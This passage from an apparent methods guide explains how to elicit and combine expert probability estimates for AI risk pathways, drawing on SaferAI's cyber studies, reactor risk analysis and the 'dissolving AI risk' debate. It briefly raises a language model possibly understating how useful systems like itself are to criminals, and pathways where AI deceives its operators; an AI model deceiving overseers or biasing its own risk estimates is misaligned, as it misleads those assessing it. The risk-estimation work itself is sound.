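Once the questions are written, the organiser has to decide who will answer them and how. Asking one well-known specialist is cheap, but people who look like the best expert often aren't, and one person's answers don't show how much informed people disagree. For its cyber models, SaferAI used several experts and the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate).

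### Two rounds and four numbers

For the hospital break-in, the protocol would work like this:

1. Investigate: each estimator reads the question and the background material alone, then sends the organiser a private answer with reasons.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group all the answers without names. The estimators compare evidence and find out whether they have read the question in the same way. They don't have to agree.
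3. Estimate: each estimator gives a second private answer, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second answers mathematically.

Estimators answer each question with four numbers. Suppose the question is "If the group has AI help, in how many of 1,000 years would it break in?" The estimator gives the lowest and highest plausible figures, then a best guess, and then their confidence that the true figure lies in that range. Asking for the range first makes people less likely to settle on a best guess and then adjust too little from it.

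Say one estimator answers 100, 400, 200 and 60 per cent. Another may give a range at 90 per cent confidence, so the organiser converts all the ranges to one level, usually 80 per cent, before comparing them:

new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80 ÷ confidence

The highest figure moves outward in the same way, so this estimator's range becomes 67 to 467. They can change it in the second round if it looks wrong. Asking everyone for an 80 per cent range from the start would be simpler, but Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, cite an earlier experiment in which people were less overconfident when they chose the confidence level themselves.

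The format does not define "best guess", which could mean the most likely value, the middle value or the average. In a lopsided range like this one, the average is probably above 200, so the organiser should tell estimators which one to give.

### What people change after a discussion

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish on one reef. Seventy-six people answered the first round and 58 completed the second, in eight groups. The researchers could later check 13 of the answers.

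Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' averages improved only slightly, because few members changed any given answer. The groups' 80 per cent ranges contained the true value 69 per cent of the time before the discussion and 77 per cent afterwards. Some of the largest gains came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant cut an estimate of starfish density from 60 to 0.6, and the measured value was 0.14.

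A second test more closely resembles the questions in a pathway because it asked for probabilities of events that either happen or don't. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people in five groups whether each of 25 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Of the 625 best guesses, 254 moved closer to the outcome after discussion, 121 moved away and 250 stayed the same. The improvements averaged 13 percentage points and the deteriorations averaged 11. Participants gave three numbers per question and no confidence level, so the results are evidence for the discussion but don't test the four-number format.

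Neither study had a comparison group that revised its answers without talking, so some of the gain may come from simply thinking again, as Hemming and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence on ranges also applies poorly to single events. Researchers can check a range against a starfish count, but one hospital suffering or avoiding a break-in this year wouldn't show whether 67 to 467 in 1,000 was a good range.

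Groups don't need to be large. In the reef study, the average of all 58 people's estimates was no better than that of a typical group of five to nine. About a quarter of participants dropped out between rounds, so Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people.

### Agreement or weights

Other procedures differ mainly in how they get from several opinions to one. SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, also begins with private answers, but the group then has to agree on a single probability distribution. If it can't, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Cooke's classical method doesn't require discussion. The experts also answer "seed" questions to which the organiser knows the answers, and they get more weight if their ranges are narrow but still contain the truth about as often as they should. A team forecasting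 antibiotic resistance, for example, used ten seed questions about past resistance rates.

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods for health care and found little or no empirical evidence for preferring one. But it warns that seeking consensus can make the final range too narrow. This is a serious drawback for AI pathways, because readers need to know how far the experts disagree.

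Performance weights have some support, including a review of 73 studies that Hemming and colleagues cite. Suitable seed questions are hard to find. An organiser can ask how long hospitals took to recover from past attacks, but someone who knows the answer may be no better at judging an AI model that doesn't exist yet. IDEA allows weights too, so one option is to include about ten seed questions in the first round and report the total with and without the weights.

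### Two groups, two answers

SaferAI's first AI exercise was a two-hour online workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It covered one stage of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates working malicious software. The researchers told the experts that the group's probability of success without AI was 25 per cent. The experts then saw five puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, one at a time. For each, they estimated the probability of success if that puzzle were the hardest the group's AI model could reliably solve.

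Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and nine took part. Two left after an hour, and the organisers excluded the answers of two others who had misread the question, so only five people's answers remained for the harder puzzles. The table gives each group's average final answer for the first four puzzles. The times are those of the fastest human team.

| Hardest puzzle the AI model can solve | Group A | Group B |
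|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that creating real malicious software is less tidy and isolated than solving puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model effectively.

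The individual answers suggest that discussion widened the gap between the groups. Before discussing the 244-minute puzzle, the groups averaged 52 and 34 per cent. Afterwards they averaged 58 and 33. In Group A, someone who had first said 40 per cent moved to 55, close to the other two. With three people in one group and two in the other, this could be chance. Still, an organiser who had run only Group A would have reported 58 per cent and close agreement among the experts. Anyone with ten or more estimators should split them into two groups that don't meet until both have given their final answers.

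The disagreement was about what the puzzles mean, so adding more puzzles wouldn't resolve it. Murray and colleagues suggest trials that measure how much better people do a realistic task with AI help. Such a trial would directly address Group B's doubt.

The workshop also showed that the question was underspecified. Participants asked how well defended the target was, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. SaferAI's later method settles the last point by defining the hardest task as one the model solves more than nine times in ten, while mostly failing at anything harder. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their answer with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Participants had only 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion.

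### The nine-expert cyber study

The December 2025 study was much larger. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated one full model, in which a criminal group of middling ability attacks small businesses. The model had ten factors, some probabilities and some quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. The experts judged each factor at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 questions. Each question needed four numbers, so every expert supplied 200 numbers in the first round, along with written reasons.

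The experts answered in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then answered again. According to SaferAI's methodology paper, this takes up to a month of part-time work per model. This is why people estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine cyber models, and a language model supplied the estimates for the other eight.

The organisers shortened the task by leaving out stages with more than an 85 per cent chance of success without AI. Leaving out one such stage makes little difference, but the effects of leaving out several multiply. Four stages at 0.85 have a combined probability of 0.52, so an AI model that made all four certain to succeed would nearly double the pathway's overall probability. An organiser who uses such a cut-off should check how many stages it excludes.

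The experts differed far more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI model in the question became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Disagreement about quantities still has a large effect on the total. Answers of 0.4 and 0.6 differ by a factor of 1.5, while answers of 20 and 200 groups differ by a factor of ten. When time for discussion is short, the experts should discuss the quantities first.

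Murray and colleagues also looked at whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took their peers' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.8 for some experts but only 0.08 for others. The group average could itself be wrong, however.

Two experts gave answers that looked odd. One gave a figure with AI help that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The other gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. The first was probably a slip, but the second could be a considered view, like Group B's, that benchmark puzzles reveal little. A spreadsheet can flag such answers as soon as the first round closes, so the facilitator can ask about them before the second round.

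Nine out of 43 is also a small, self-selected share. People willing to give up weeks for this work may be more worried about AI than those who declined, or more interested in it. Organizers could easily ask those who decline for one number, the direct total, and compare it with the direct totals of those who accept.

### Specialists and generalist forecasters

Credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted who would do well on a topic, and colleagues' recommendations didn't reliably identify the best judges. Participants named men as experts more than twice as often as women, but women's 80 per cent ranges, which were somewhat wider, contained the truth 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for men's. In the replication study, people who scored higher on a quiz about statistics and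 research methods made better forecasts after discussion, and so did people who considered a wider variety of reasons.

These findings seem to favour good generalists, such as superforecasters, but specialists have recently forecast AI more accurately. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

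This is a good reason not to rely on superforecasters alone for a stage that depends on how soon an AI system will exist. It is weaker evidence about the other stages, because Todd's comparison concerns the pace of AI, and someone who misjudges that can still be right about how quickly a hospital restores its systems. The forecasts in such a comparison also tend to succeed or fail together. When AI progresses quickly for eighteen months, everyone who expected this does well on many questions at once, so dozens of questions may amount to only a few independent tests.

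The stages can therefore go to different people. AI researchers are the natural choice for estimating what AI systems will be able to do and when, and hospital security staff for estimating break-ins and recovery. Generalists are better placed to estimate stages that depend on how governments or companies react, and they can lead the discussions, as they did in the cyber study. If a question states what the AI model can do, generalists don't have to predict when that ability will arrive, the part of the task that superforecasters did worst on. They may still underestimate the ability's effects. Specialists and generalists should both estimate at least one important stage, with their answers reported separately.

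### Language models as estimators

A language model can answer thousands of questions much faster than a human panel can. For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it play five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and analyse each benchmark task before estimating. A second round made little difference, so they used only one.

On the one model that people had also estimated, the results were mixed.

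| | Language model compared with the nine experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6 per cent on average, and never more than 15 per cent apart |
| Quantities | Often lower, by up to 70 per cent |
| Increase in total risk from AI | Much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten |
| Disagreement among estimators | Smaller |
| Uncertainty about more capable AI | No clear growth, whereas the experts' uncertainty grew |

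A model's probability estimates can therefore be close to people's while its total is very different. If its estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each half of people's, its total will be an eighth of theirs.

Agreement also depends on which people you compare the language model with. In an earlier test, its estimates closely followed those of one of two expert groups, Group B. Murray and colleagues note that the reasons it gave were more pessimistic than the experts' about how useful a puzzle-solving AI model would be to criminals. If the panel had contained only people like those in Group B, the language model would probably have looked more accurate, though nobody knows which group was right.

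When one language model answers under five identities, all five share the same training, so treating them as five experts counts much the same opinion five times. A narrow spread among their answers is therefore not good evidence of certainty. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, although these models learn from much of the same text.

Some answers were also inconsistent. The instructions said that the imagined AI model could solve every task up to the one described, so its estimated usefulness should never have fallen as the tasks got harder, but for some factors it did. In two of the eight scenarios that only the language model judged, total risk was lower with current AI than with none. The language model's written reasons suggested that AI tools would hinder the attackers. But part of the drop arose because the language model often gave a narrower, more symmetric range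 where the baseline range had a long upper tail, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

An organiser can screen candidate models for some of these problems with Paleka and colleagues' two-stage check, because failing it was associated with worse forecasts. Passing is only a minimum requirement. SaferAI's estimator gave answers within 3.6 percentage points of each other when the researchers described the same AI models by their scores on two different benchmarks, but an estimator this stable can still be consistently too high or too low.

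Using an AI model as an estimator raises a further problem when the subject is AI itself. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates, and its own Cybench result defined "current AI". It was partly judging how useful a system like itself would be to criminals, and it gave lower figures than people did. This doesn't prove bias, since some human experts were just as cautious. But a model's training data may describe older and weaker AI systems, and its developer has trained it in how to talk about AI and may have an interest in a low figure. If the pathway concerns AI systems that deceive their operators, an estimate from the kind of system in question is very weak evidence.

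Language models also helped to rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty and, in the pilot, to write the task descriptions that the human experts read. A shared misunderstanding could therefore affect both the questions and the answers, and comparing the experts' answers with the models' would not reveal it.

For now, a language model is most useful as an additional estimator whose answers the organiser reports separately. It can also answer each question in ten different wordings or orders, each in a fresh session, which would exhaust a human panel. If a small change of wording moves its answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the question probably needs rewriting before the panel sees it.

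### When the benchmark runs out

Conditions such as "an AI model that can solve this puzzle" go out of date quickly. SaferAI avoided saturated benchmarks, on which the leading models score too close to the maximum to be told apart, but its conditions date from 2025. GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20 per cent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55 per cent by that October. Much stronger models have appeared since then, so an organiser working in December 2026 should assume that the best of them solve nearly all of Cybench unless a current score shows otherwise. BountyBench was further from saturation, with a best score of 12.5 per cent in the study, but that figure is just as old.

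Models have approached the maximum score on other benchmarks faster than informed people expected. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, predicted a score of 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94 per cent by September.

Suppose the hospital's estimators put the probability of a break-in at 0.12 if the AI model can solve only the easiest of five tasks, rising to 0.30 if it can solve the hardest. Once a model solves all five, a model released a year later may be far more capable but will still get 0.30, because the estimators weren't asked about harder tasks. The lower estimates will then apply only to weaker models, including ones that criminals might run on their own computers.

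The top answer can serve as a minimum for all later models if the estimators pictured a model that had only just managed the hardest task and if the score reflects real ability. But scores can also rise because developers trained a model on the benchmark's own tasks, and then even 0.30 may be too high.

If harder tasks become available, the organiser can add levels above the old ones and ask only about those, preferably with some of the same estimators. The organiser can also describe the ability in words, such as "an AI model that can complete, without help, a week's work by a skilled security tester". This description lasts longer than a score, but someone has to decide whether a given model meets it, and estimators may picture different kinds of work. Trials can compare people working with and without AI, which avoids guessing what a puzzle result means, but their results apply only to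 the AI models tested and go out of date as new ones appear.

Before the first round, the organiser should look up the leading score on every benchmark in the questions and replace any benchmark where that score is close to the maximum. They should also record each score and its date next to the answers, so that someone reading the estimate a year later can see which AI models it still covers.

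## Combining stages and estimators into one total

After the final round, the organiser has a table of answers with a row for each estimator and a column for each stage. The organiser can get a total by multiplying across each row and averaging the products, or by averaging down each column and multiplying the averages. The two methods can give very different results.

### Average of products or product of averages

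Suppose two estimators judge two stages.

| First estimator | Second estimator | Average of products | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.2 | 43% | 30% |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.9 | 18% | 30% |

Each stage averages 0.55 in both cases, so multiplying the averages gives 30 per cent both times. But the individual products are 0.81 and 0.04 in the first case, and 0.18 for both people in the second. The gap between the two methods is the covariance of the answers:

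average of products = product of averages + covariance

To find the covariance, we multiply each estimator's difference from the average at one stage by their difference at the other, then average these products across estimators. In the first case, one estimator is 0.35 above average at both stages and the other is 0.35 below at both, so the covariance is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12. In the second case, it is about −0.12.

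Averaging the products treats each row as one view of the whole pathway. Averaging the columns first pairs every answer for stage 1 with every answer for stage 2. The four possible pairs in the first case have products of 0.81, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04, which average 30 per cent. Averaging the columns first therefore assumes that who is right about stage 1 is independent of who is right about stage 2.

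That assumption is strange for a chain, because the stage 2 answers apply only if stage 1 has happened. Stage 1 happening would be evidence for the estimator who gave it 0.9 over the one who gave it 0.2, so the first estimator's stage 2 answer should count for more. Weighting the stage 2 answers 0.9 to 0.2 gives an average of 0.77. Multiplying that by 0.55, the average stage 1 answer, gives 43 per cent, the same as averaging the two estimators' products.

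The gap grows with the number of stages. If one estimator gives 0.9 for each of six stages and the other gives 0.2, the average of the products is 27 per cent and the product of the averages is 2.8 per cent. Estimators who are generally optimistic or pessimistic about AI will produce this pattern. The covariance can also be negative, as with the estimators who imagined different passwords, or the superforecasters who gave higher figures than Carlsmith for his first three premises and lower ones for the last three.

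By default, the organiser should calculate each person's total before combining answers across people. This is impossible when hospital staff judge one stage and AI researchers another, because nobody has answered for every stage. The organiser can still find the limits within which the average of the products must lie. Pairing the highest answers for one stage with the highest for the other gives the upper limit, which is 43 per cent in the example. Pairing the highest with the lowest gives the lower limit, which is 18 per cent. Medians need the same care, since the superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 per cent but their stated total was 1 per cent.

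### Which average to use

Suppose five estimators have individual totals of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 4 and 20 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 5.1 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the geometric mean of odds is 1.4 per cent. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

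| | Original answers | Lowest answer cut to 0.001% | Highest answer raised to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.1% | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 0.55% | 1.8% |

With small probabilities, the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answer. Without the estimator who said 20 per cent, the mean would be 1.4 per cent. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low answers, and a single zero makes it zero. The median ignores both extremes, so it is less affected by mistakes, but it can also miss a lone estimator who has noticed something the others haven't.

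The choice can change what people do. If an outage would cost $10 million and protection costs $300,000, the protection is worth buying at an outage probability of 5.1 per cent, where the expected loss is $510,000, but not at 1.4 per cent, where it is $140,000.

The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* reports a geometric mean of odds, and its readers argued about whether that was the right average to use. One reader considered a gamble in which your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 49 per cent. Your overall chance is the arithmetic mean, 25 per cent, so a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9 per cent, which would make the same bet look like an average loss of $11. But the same reader thought geometric pooling was reasonable for combining experts' forecasts, as opposed to one person's uncertainty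 about which world they are in. Another reader called it a good default for forecasters of similar standing, with exceptions.

Some evidence from forecasting tournaments supports working with odds. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared ways to combine forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. A method that averages the log odds and then moves the result away from 50 per cent did better than several common alternatives. The second step is called extremizing, and its simplest form is to raise the odds to a power greater than one.

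The argument for extremizing is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and so gives a probability closer to 0.5. If five people have five different reasons to think an event unlikely, the reasons together justify a lower probability than any of the five gave. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) adds that random errors in forecasts near 0 or 1 are mostly towards the middle, which pulls the arithmetic mean the same way.

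The case for applying a power is much weaker for AI catastrophes. Estimators who have read the same few reports don't have separate reasons for their answers, and there are no past outcomes from which to choose the power. The choice also has a large effect on small probabilities, since a power of 1.5 would turn the 1.4 per cent above into 0.16 per cent. An organiser should therefore not apply a power to such totals.

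The right average depends on why the estimators differ. If their answers are noisy readings of the same evidence, the median or the geometric mean of odds removes much of the noise. If they hold rival views, one of which may be roughly right, the arithmetic mean weights each view by the number of estimators who hold it. Disagreement about AI risk often looks like a disagreement between rival views, as when SaferAI's two groups drew opposite lessons from the same hacking puzzles. In that case, the arithmetic mean of the individual totals is the better headline figure for a decision, with the median reported beside it. The organiser should choose the averaging rule before seeing the answers.

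### Monte Carlo simulation

Estimators who give ranges have said more than a single number per stage. Monte Carlo simulation carries that uncertainty through to the total:

1. Fit a probability distribution to each range.
2. Draw one number at random from each stage's distribution.
3. Multiply the numbers to get one possible total.
4. Repeat many thousands of times.
5. Report the mean of the totals and how widely they spread.

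Suppose an estimator's best guess for a stage is 0.20, with an 80 per cent range from 0.09 to 0.51. A beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1, fits these figures well. For a chain of three such stages, the first draw might be 0.31, 0.12 and 0.45, which multiplied together give a total of 1.7 per cent. The second might be 0.18, 0.40 and 0.27, for a total of 1.9 per cent.

The fitted curve peaks at 0.20 but has a mean of 0.29, because the range extends further upwards than downwards. Multiplying the three best guesses gives 0.8 per cent, while the mean of the simulated totals is 2.3 per cent. Murray and colleagues assume that their experts' best guesses are most likely values, which people find easier to give than averages, and warn that combining such values directly is statistically unsound. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers,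 they use a related curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

where the lowest and highest are the ends of the fitted curve. A curve from 5 to 60 groups that peaks at 10 has a mean of 17.5.

Wide distributions need many draws. *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (Deng, 2018) considers a quantity whose 95th percentile is ten times its median. Estimating its mean to within about 1 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, takes some 170,000 draws. If the 95th percentile is only three times the median, 16,500 are enough. Estimating the 95th percentile itself takes more draws in both cases. More draws reduce sampling error but don't correct badly judged ranges.

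If the simulation draws each stage independently, the mean of the totals equals the product of the stage means. That product can be calculated by hand, so the simulation adds only the spread. When the draws are linked, it also affects the mean. The most obvious link is between answers from the same person.

### Drawing from one expert at a time

Each run of SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. Murray and colleagues do this to preserve the correlation between an expert's answers. For the two estimators, one of whom answered 0.9 for both stages and the other 0.2, half of the runs would give 81 per cent and half 4 per cent, with a mean of 43 per cent. Picking a new expert for each stage would give a mean of 30 per cent.

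The result is a mixture of the experts' views and can be very lopsided. In the model that nine people judged, at least three-quarters of the simulated totals were below the mean total risk. A few runs with very high damage account for much of the expected loss. An organiser can check whether those runs come from one expert by repeating the simulation with each expert left out in turn.

Drawing from one expert at a time doesn't link the errors within that expert's answers. Each factor is still drawn separately, so if an expert is unsure whether AI models help attackers at all, a single sample can make the models very useful at one stage and useless at the next.

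### One unknown that affects several stages

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this kind of error since Apostolakis and Kaplan described it in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). Suppose a reactor loses cooling if two identical pumps both fail, and engineers estimate the failure rate of both from the same records. If the true rate is higher than they think, it is higher for both pumps. This link, called the state-of-knowledge correlation, comes from the engineers' uncertainty about the rate and would exist even if nothing physical connected the pumps.

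If X is the uncertain failure probability, the chance that both pumps fail is the mean of X², and

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

Drawing a failure probability separately for each of the two pumps leaves out the variance in that probability. In Deng's example, a pump has a 0.014 per cent chance of failing during a 24-hour run. The probability that two pumps fail is 1.9 in 100 million with separate draws and 5.8 in 100 million with a shared draw, three times as high. The probability that three pumps all fail is 15 times as high with a shared draw.

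The same thing can happen in the hospital pathway. Suppose the estimator thinks the AI model is equally likely to be very useful or hardly useful to attackers. If it is very useful, the break-in has probability 0.35 and the long outage 0.7. If it is hardly useful, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.1. The averages are 0.2 and 0.4, as in the original example, and the group gets AI help with probability 0.5 either way.

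| Break-in drawn as if the model is | Outage drawn as if the model is | Total | Share of separate draws | Share of shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very useful | Very useful | 12.25% | 25% | 50% |
| Very useful | Hardly useful | 1.75% | 25% | 0% |
| Hardly useful | Very useful | 1.75% | 25% | 0% |
| Hardly useful | Hardly useful | 0.25% | 25% | 50% |
| Mean | | | 4.0% | 6.25% |

In half of the separate draws, the same AI model is both very useful and barely useful, which is impossible. Excluding these draws raises the mean by more than 50%.

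An estimator who conditions fully on the earlier stages would avoid the error without any simulation. A successful break-in makes it 87.5 per cent likely that the model is very useful, so the probability of the outage should be 0.625, not 0.4, and the total is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.625, or 6.25 per cent. The analyst has to know whether the estimator already allowed for what the break-in reveals, because linking the draws would then count the same evidence twice. Asking for each stage's probability at each level of usefulness, as for a common cause, is safer.

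The calculation for a single attack is the same as the one for skilled and unskilled attackers, but the calculation for several attacks is different. If the AI model's usefulness varied independently from one group to the next, ten groups would have a 48 per cent chance of causing at least one long outage. If its usefulness is a single unknown fact about the model, the groups succeed or fail together more often, and the chance is 38 per cent, although the expected number of outages is the same.

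The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tells analysts to group all events whose probabilities come from the same data, and to use the same random draw for the whole group in each simulation run. It warns that ignoring the correlation between these probabilities understates the mean and the spread, and can lead analysts to discard a sequence of failures as too unlikely to matter. It also requires analysts to treat common-cause failures separately, because events that share a cause of failure are linked in a different way from events that share data.

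In reactor studies the effect is often small. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, found that the effect raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10 per cent in several plant models, though it can be significant for accidents in which two valves rupture together. A reactor total adds up many failure sequences, most of which don't contain two events estimated from the same data. EPRI calculates that when the events in such a pair are very uncertain, each with a 95th percentile ten times its median, the effect stays below 10 per cent only if sequences with these pairs make up less than about 2 per cent of the total. In a chained estimate of AI risk, a single sequence makes up the whole total, and nearly every stage may depend on the same guess about AI capabilities.

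Recent AI risk models still leave out correlation between stages. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply conditional probabilities for the phases of a cyberattack and state that they neglect this correlation. They chose their figures as illustrative guesses, and anyone who later puts ranges around them will need to correlate the random draws across stages.

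### Repairing and weighting by coherence

Some rows of the table will be inconsistent. One estimator in an earlier example gave 0.5 for AI help, 0.2 for a break-in given AI help and 0.16 for both, although the first two multiply to 0.10. If the estimator is no longer available to resolve the conflict, the analyst can use the coherent set of answers closest to the original ones. Minimising the sum of the squared changes gives 0.51, 0.22 and 0.11. With 0.4 for the final stage, the total is 4.6 per cent, between the 4 per cent from the conditional answer and the 6.4 per cent from the joint one.

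Which answers are "closest" depends on how the analyst measures change. If the analyst minimises proportional changes, so that going from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8, the repaired answers are 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14, and the total is 5.5 per cent. Proportional changes suit small probabilities better, because minimising squared changes gives little weight to a shift from 0.01 to 0.03, even though that shift triples the total. Neither repair adds any information about hospitals, and adjusting a language model's forecasts this way did not reliably improve them in tests by Paleka and colleagues.

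Incoherence may be more useful for deciding how much weight to give each forecaster. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked forecasters extra questions that were logically related to the main one. They used the answers to adjust each person's forecasts to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose original answers needed less adjustment. In data from two studies, this method improved accuracy by up to 30 per cent over a simple average. It also helped with people who say "50 per cent" to mean that they don't know.

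That is a good result for a method that doesn't need past outcomes, since none are available for AI catastrophes. But the method gives more weight to anyone who notices the related questions and does the multiplication, and an estimator who ignores every condition can be perfectly coherent. With five or ten estimators, one or two people's answers could also determine most of the total. The coherence-weighted total is worth calculating as a check on the equally weighted one. If the two differ widely, the organiser should find out whose answers cause the difference.

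### The "dissolving AI risk" argument

Some people go further and conclude from simulated totals that the risk is lower than most estimates suggest. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for an essay contest in 2022, Bates collected people's probabilities for a chain of stages much like Carlsmith's and combined the answers at random into many synthetic forecasts. Each forecast multiplies its stage probabilities together, so a single small one makes the total small. Most of the forecasts therefore came out low, with a few very high ones. Bates concluded that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3 per cent, and gave 1.6 per cent as the best single estimate.

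The 1.6 per cent figure is the geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean of the same synthetic forecasts is 9.65 per cent, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*. That was in line with the figures the contest had asked entrants to challenge. Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the shape of the distribution, which no single number can show.

The shape of the distribution doesn't by itself make the risk low. In typical reactor studies the mean lies around the 70th to 80th percentile, according to the NRC, so there too the true risk is probably below the mean, but regulators still compare the mean with their limits. One of Bates's readers made a similar point with urns. A 10 per cent chance of drawing a dangerous ball can come from two equally likely urns with risks of 1 and 19 per cent, or from a 90 per cent chance of an urn with a risk of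 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of one with a risk of 99.1 per cent. In the second case you get a nearly harmless urn nine times out of ten, but until you know which urn you have, your risk is still 10 per cent. The distribution is useful if you can find out which urn you have, and Bates recommended spending more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

A more technical objection is that the simulation draws each stage independently, so it mixes one person's answer about alignment with another's about deployment. This can change the total substantially, as it does for the two estimators when one answers 0.9 to all six stages and the other answers 0.2.

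| | One estimator per run | A new estimator for each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 27% | 2.8% |
| Share of runs with a risk below 3% | 50% | 89% |

Drawing each stage's answer independently puts most of the probability in low-risk worlds, although both estimators use the same answers. If people who are pessimistic at one stage tend to be pessimistic at the others, mixing different people's answers lowers the mean and accounts for part of Bates's result. If they tend to be optimistic at the others, mixing raises the mean. Anyone with the original answers can check by multiplying each person's own answers across the stages.

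### What to report

The organiser should publish the table itself, without names, so that readers can apply a different rule. For three hospital estimators it might look like this.

| Estimator | AI help | Break-in, given AI help | Long outage, given both | Product | Direct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4.0% | 5% |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 9.0% | 8% |
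| Mean | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 4.4% | 4.7% |

The headline is then "4.4 per cent, with individual totals from 0.1 to 9 per cent", followed by the median, 4 per cent. Multiplying the stage means would have given 2.8 per cent. If the estimators also gave ranges, the report should include each estimator's simulated spread and state which draws the analyst linked.

In the second row, the direct total is ten times the product, a conflict hidden by the close agreement between 4.4 and 4.7 per cent. The organiser should ask that estimator to explain the difference before publication and print the explanation with the figures. The second estimator also gives the first stage a far lower probability than the other two estimators do, so new evidence about how easily criminals get past an AI model's safeguards would do the most to bring the three totals closer together.

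## Testing whether the total can be trusted

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check the total against outcomes. Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for outcomes would defeat the purpose of the estimate.

If an event has never happened, that sets only a loose upper limit on its probability. When it has had n separate yearly chances to happen, a yearly probability above about 3 ÷ n is hard to believe, because the chance of seeing no events would then be below 5 per cent. Thirty years without the event make a yearly risk above 10 per cent unlikely, but are too few to distinguish a risk of 4 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Murray and colleagues mention biological weapons as one area where the lack of recent attacks does set an upper bound, but most of the years without attacks came before AI models could have helped an attacker.

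The organiser can still test parts of the estimate, the people who made it, and whether their answers fit together. The table lists the main tests, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score the stages that resolve | The estimators judged those stages well | Later stages, which may never resolve |
| Compare one stage with past records or a trial | That stage is about right for the period and AI models covered | All other stages, and newer AI models |
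| Ask again when a condition comes true | The estimators had foreseen what the condition would imply | Whether the old and new answers are both wrong |
| Ask questions with known answers | The estimators know how much they know about their field | Whether that skill extends to unprecedented events |
| Check consistency and sensitivity | The answers don't conflict, and the total doesn't hang on one shaky figure | Whether any answer is accurate |
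| Plant errors for a reviewer to find | The reviewer recognises some wrong values | Mistakes that the reviewer and the estimators share |

### Scoring conditional forecasts

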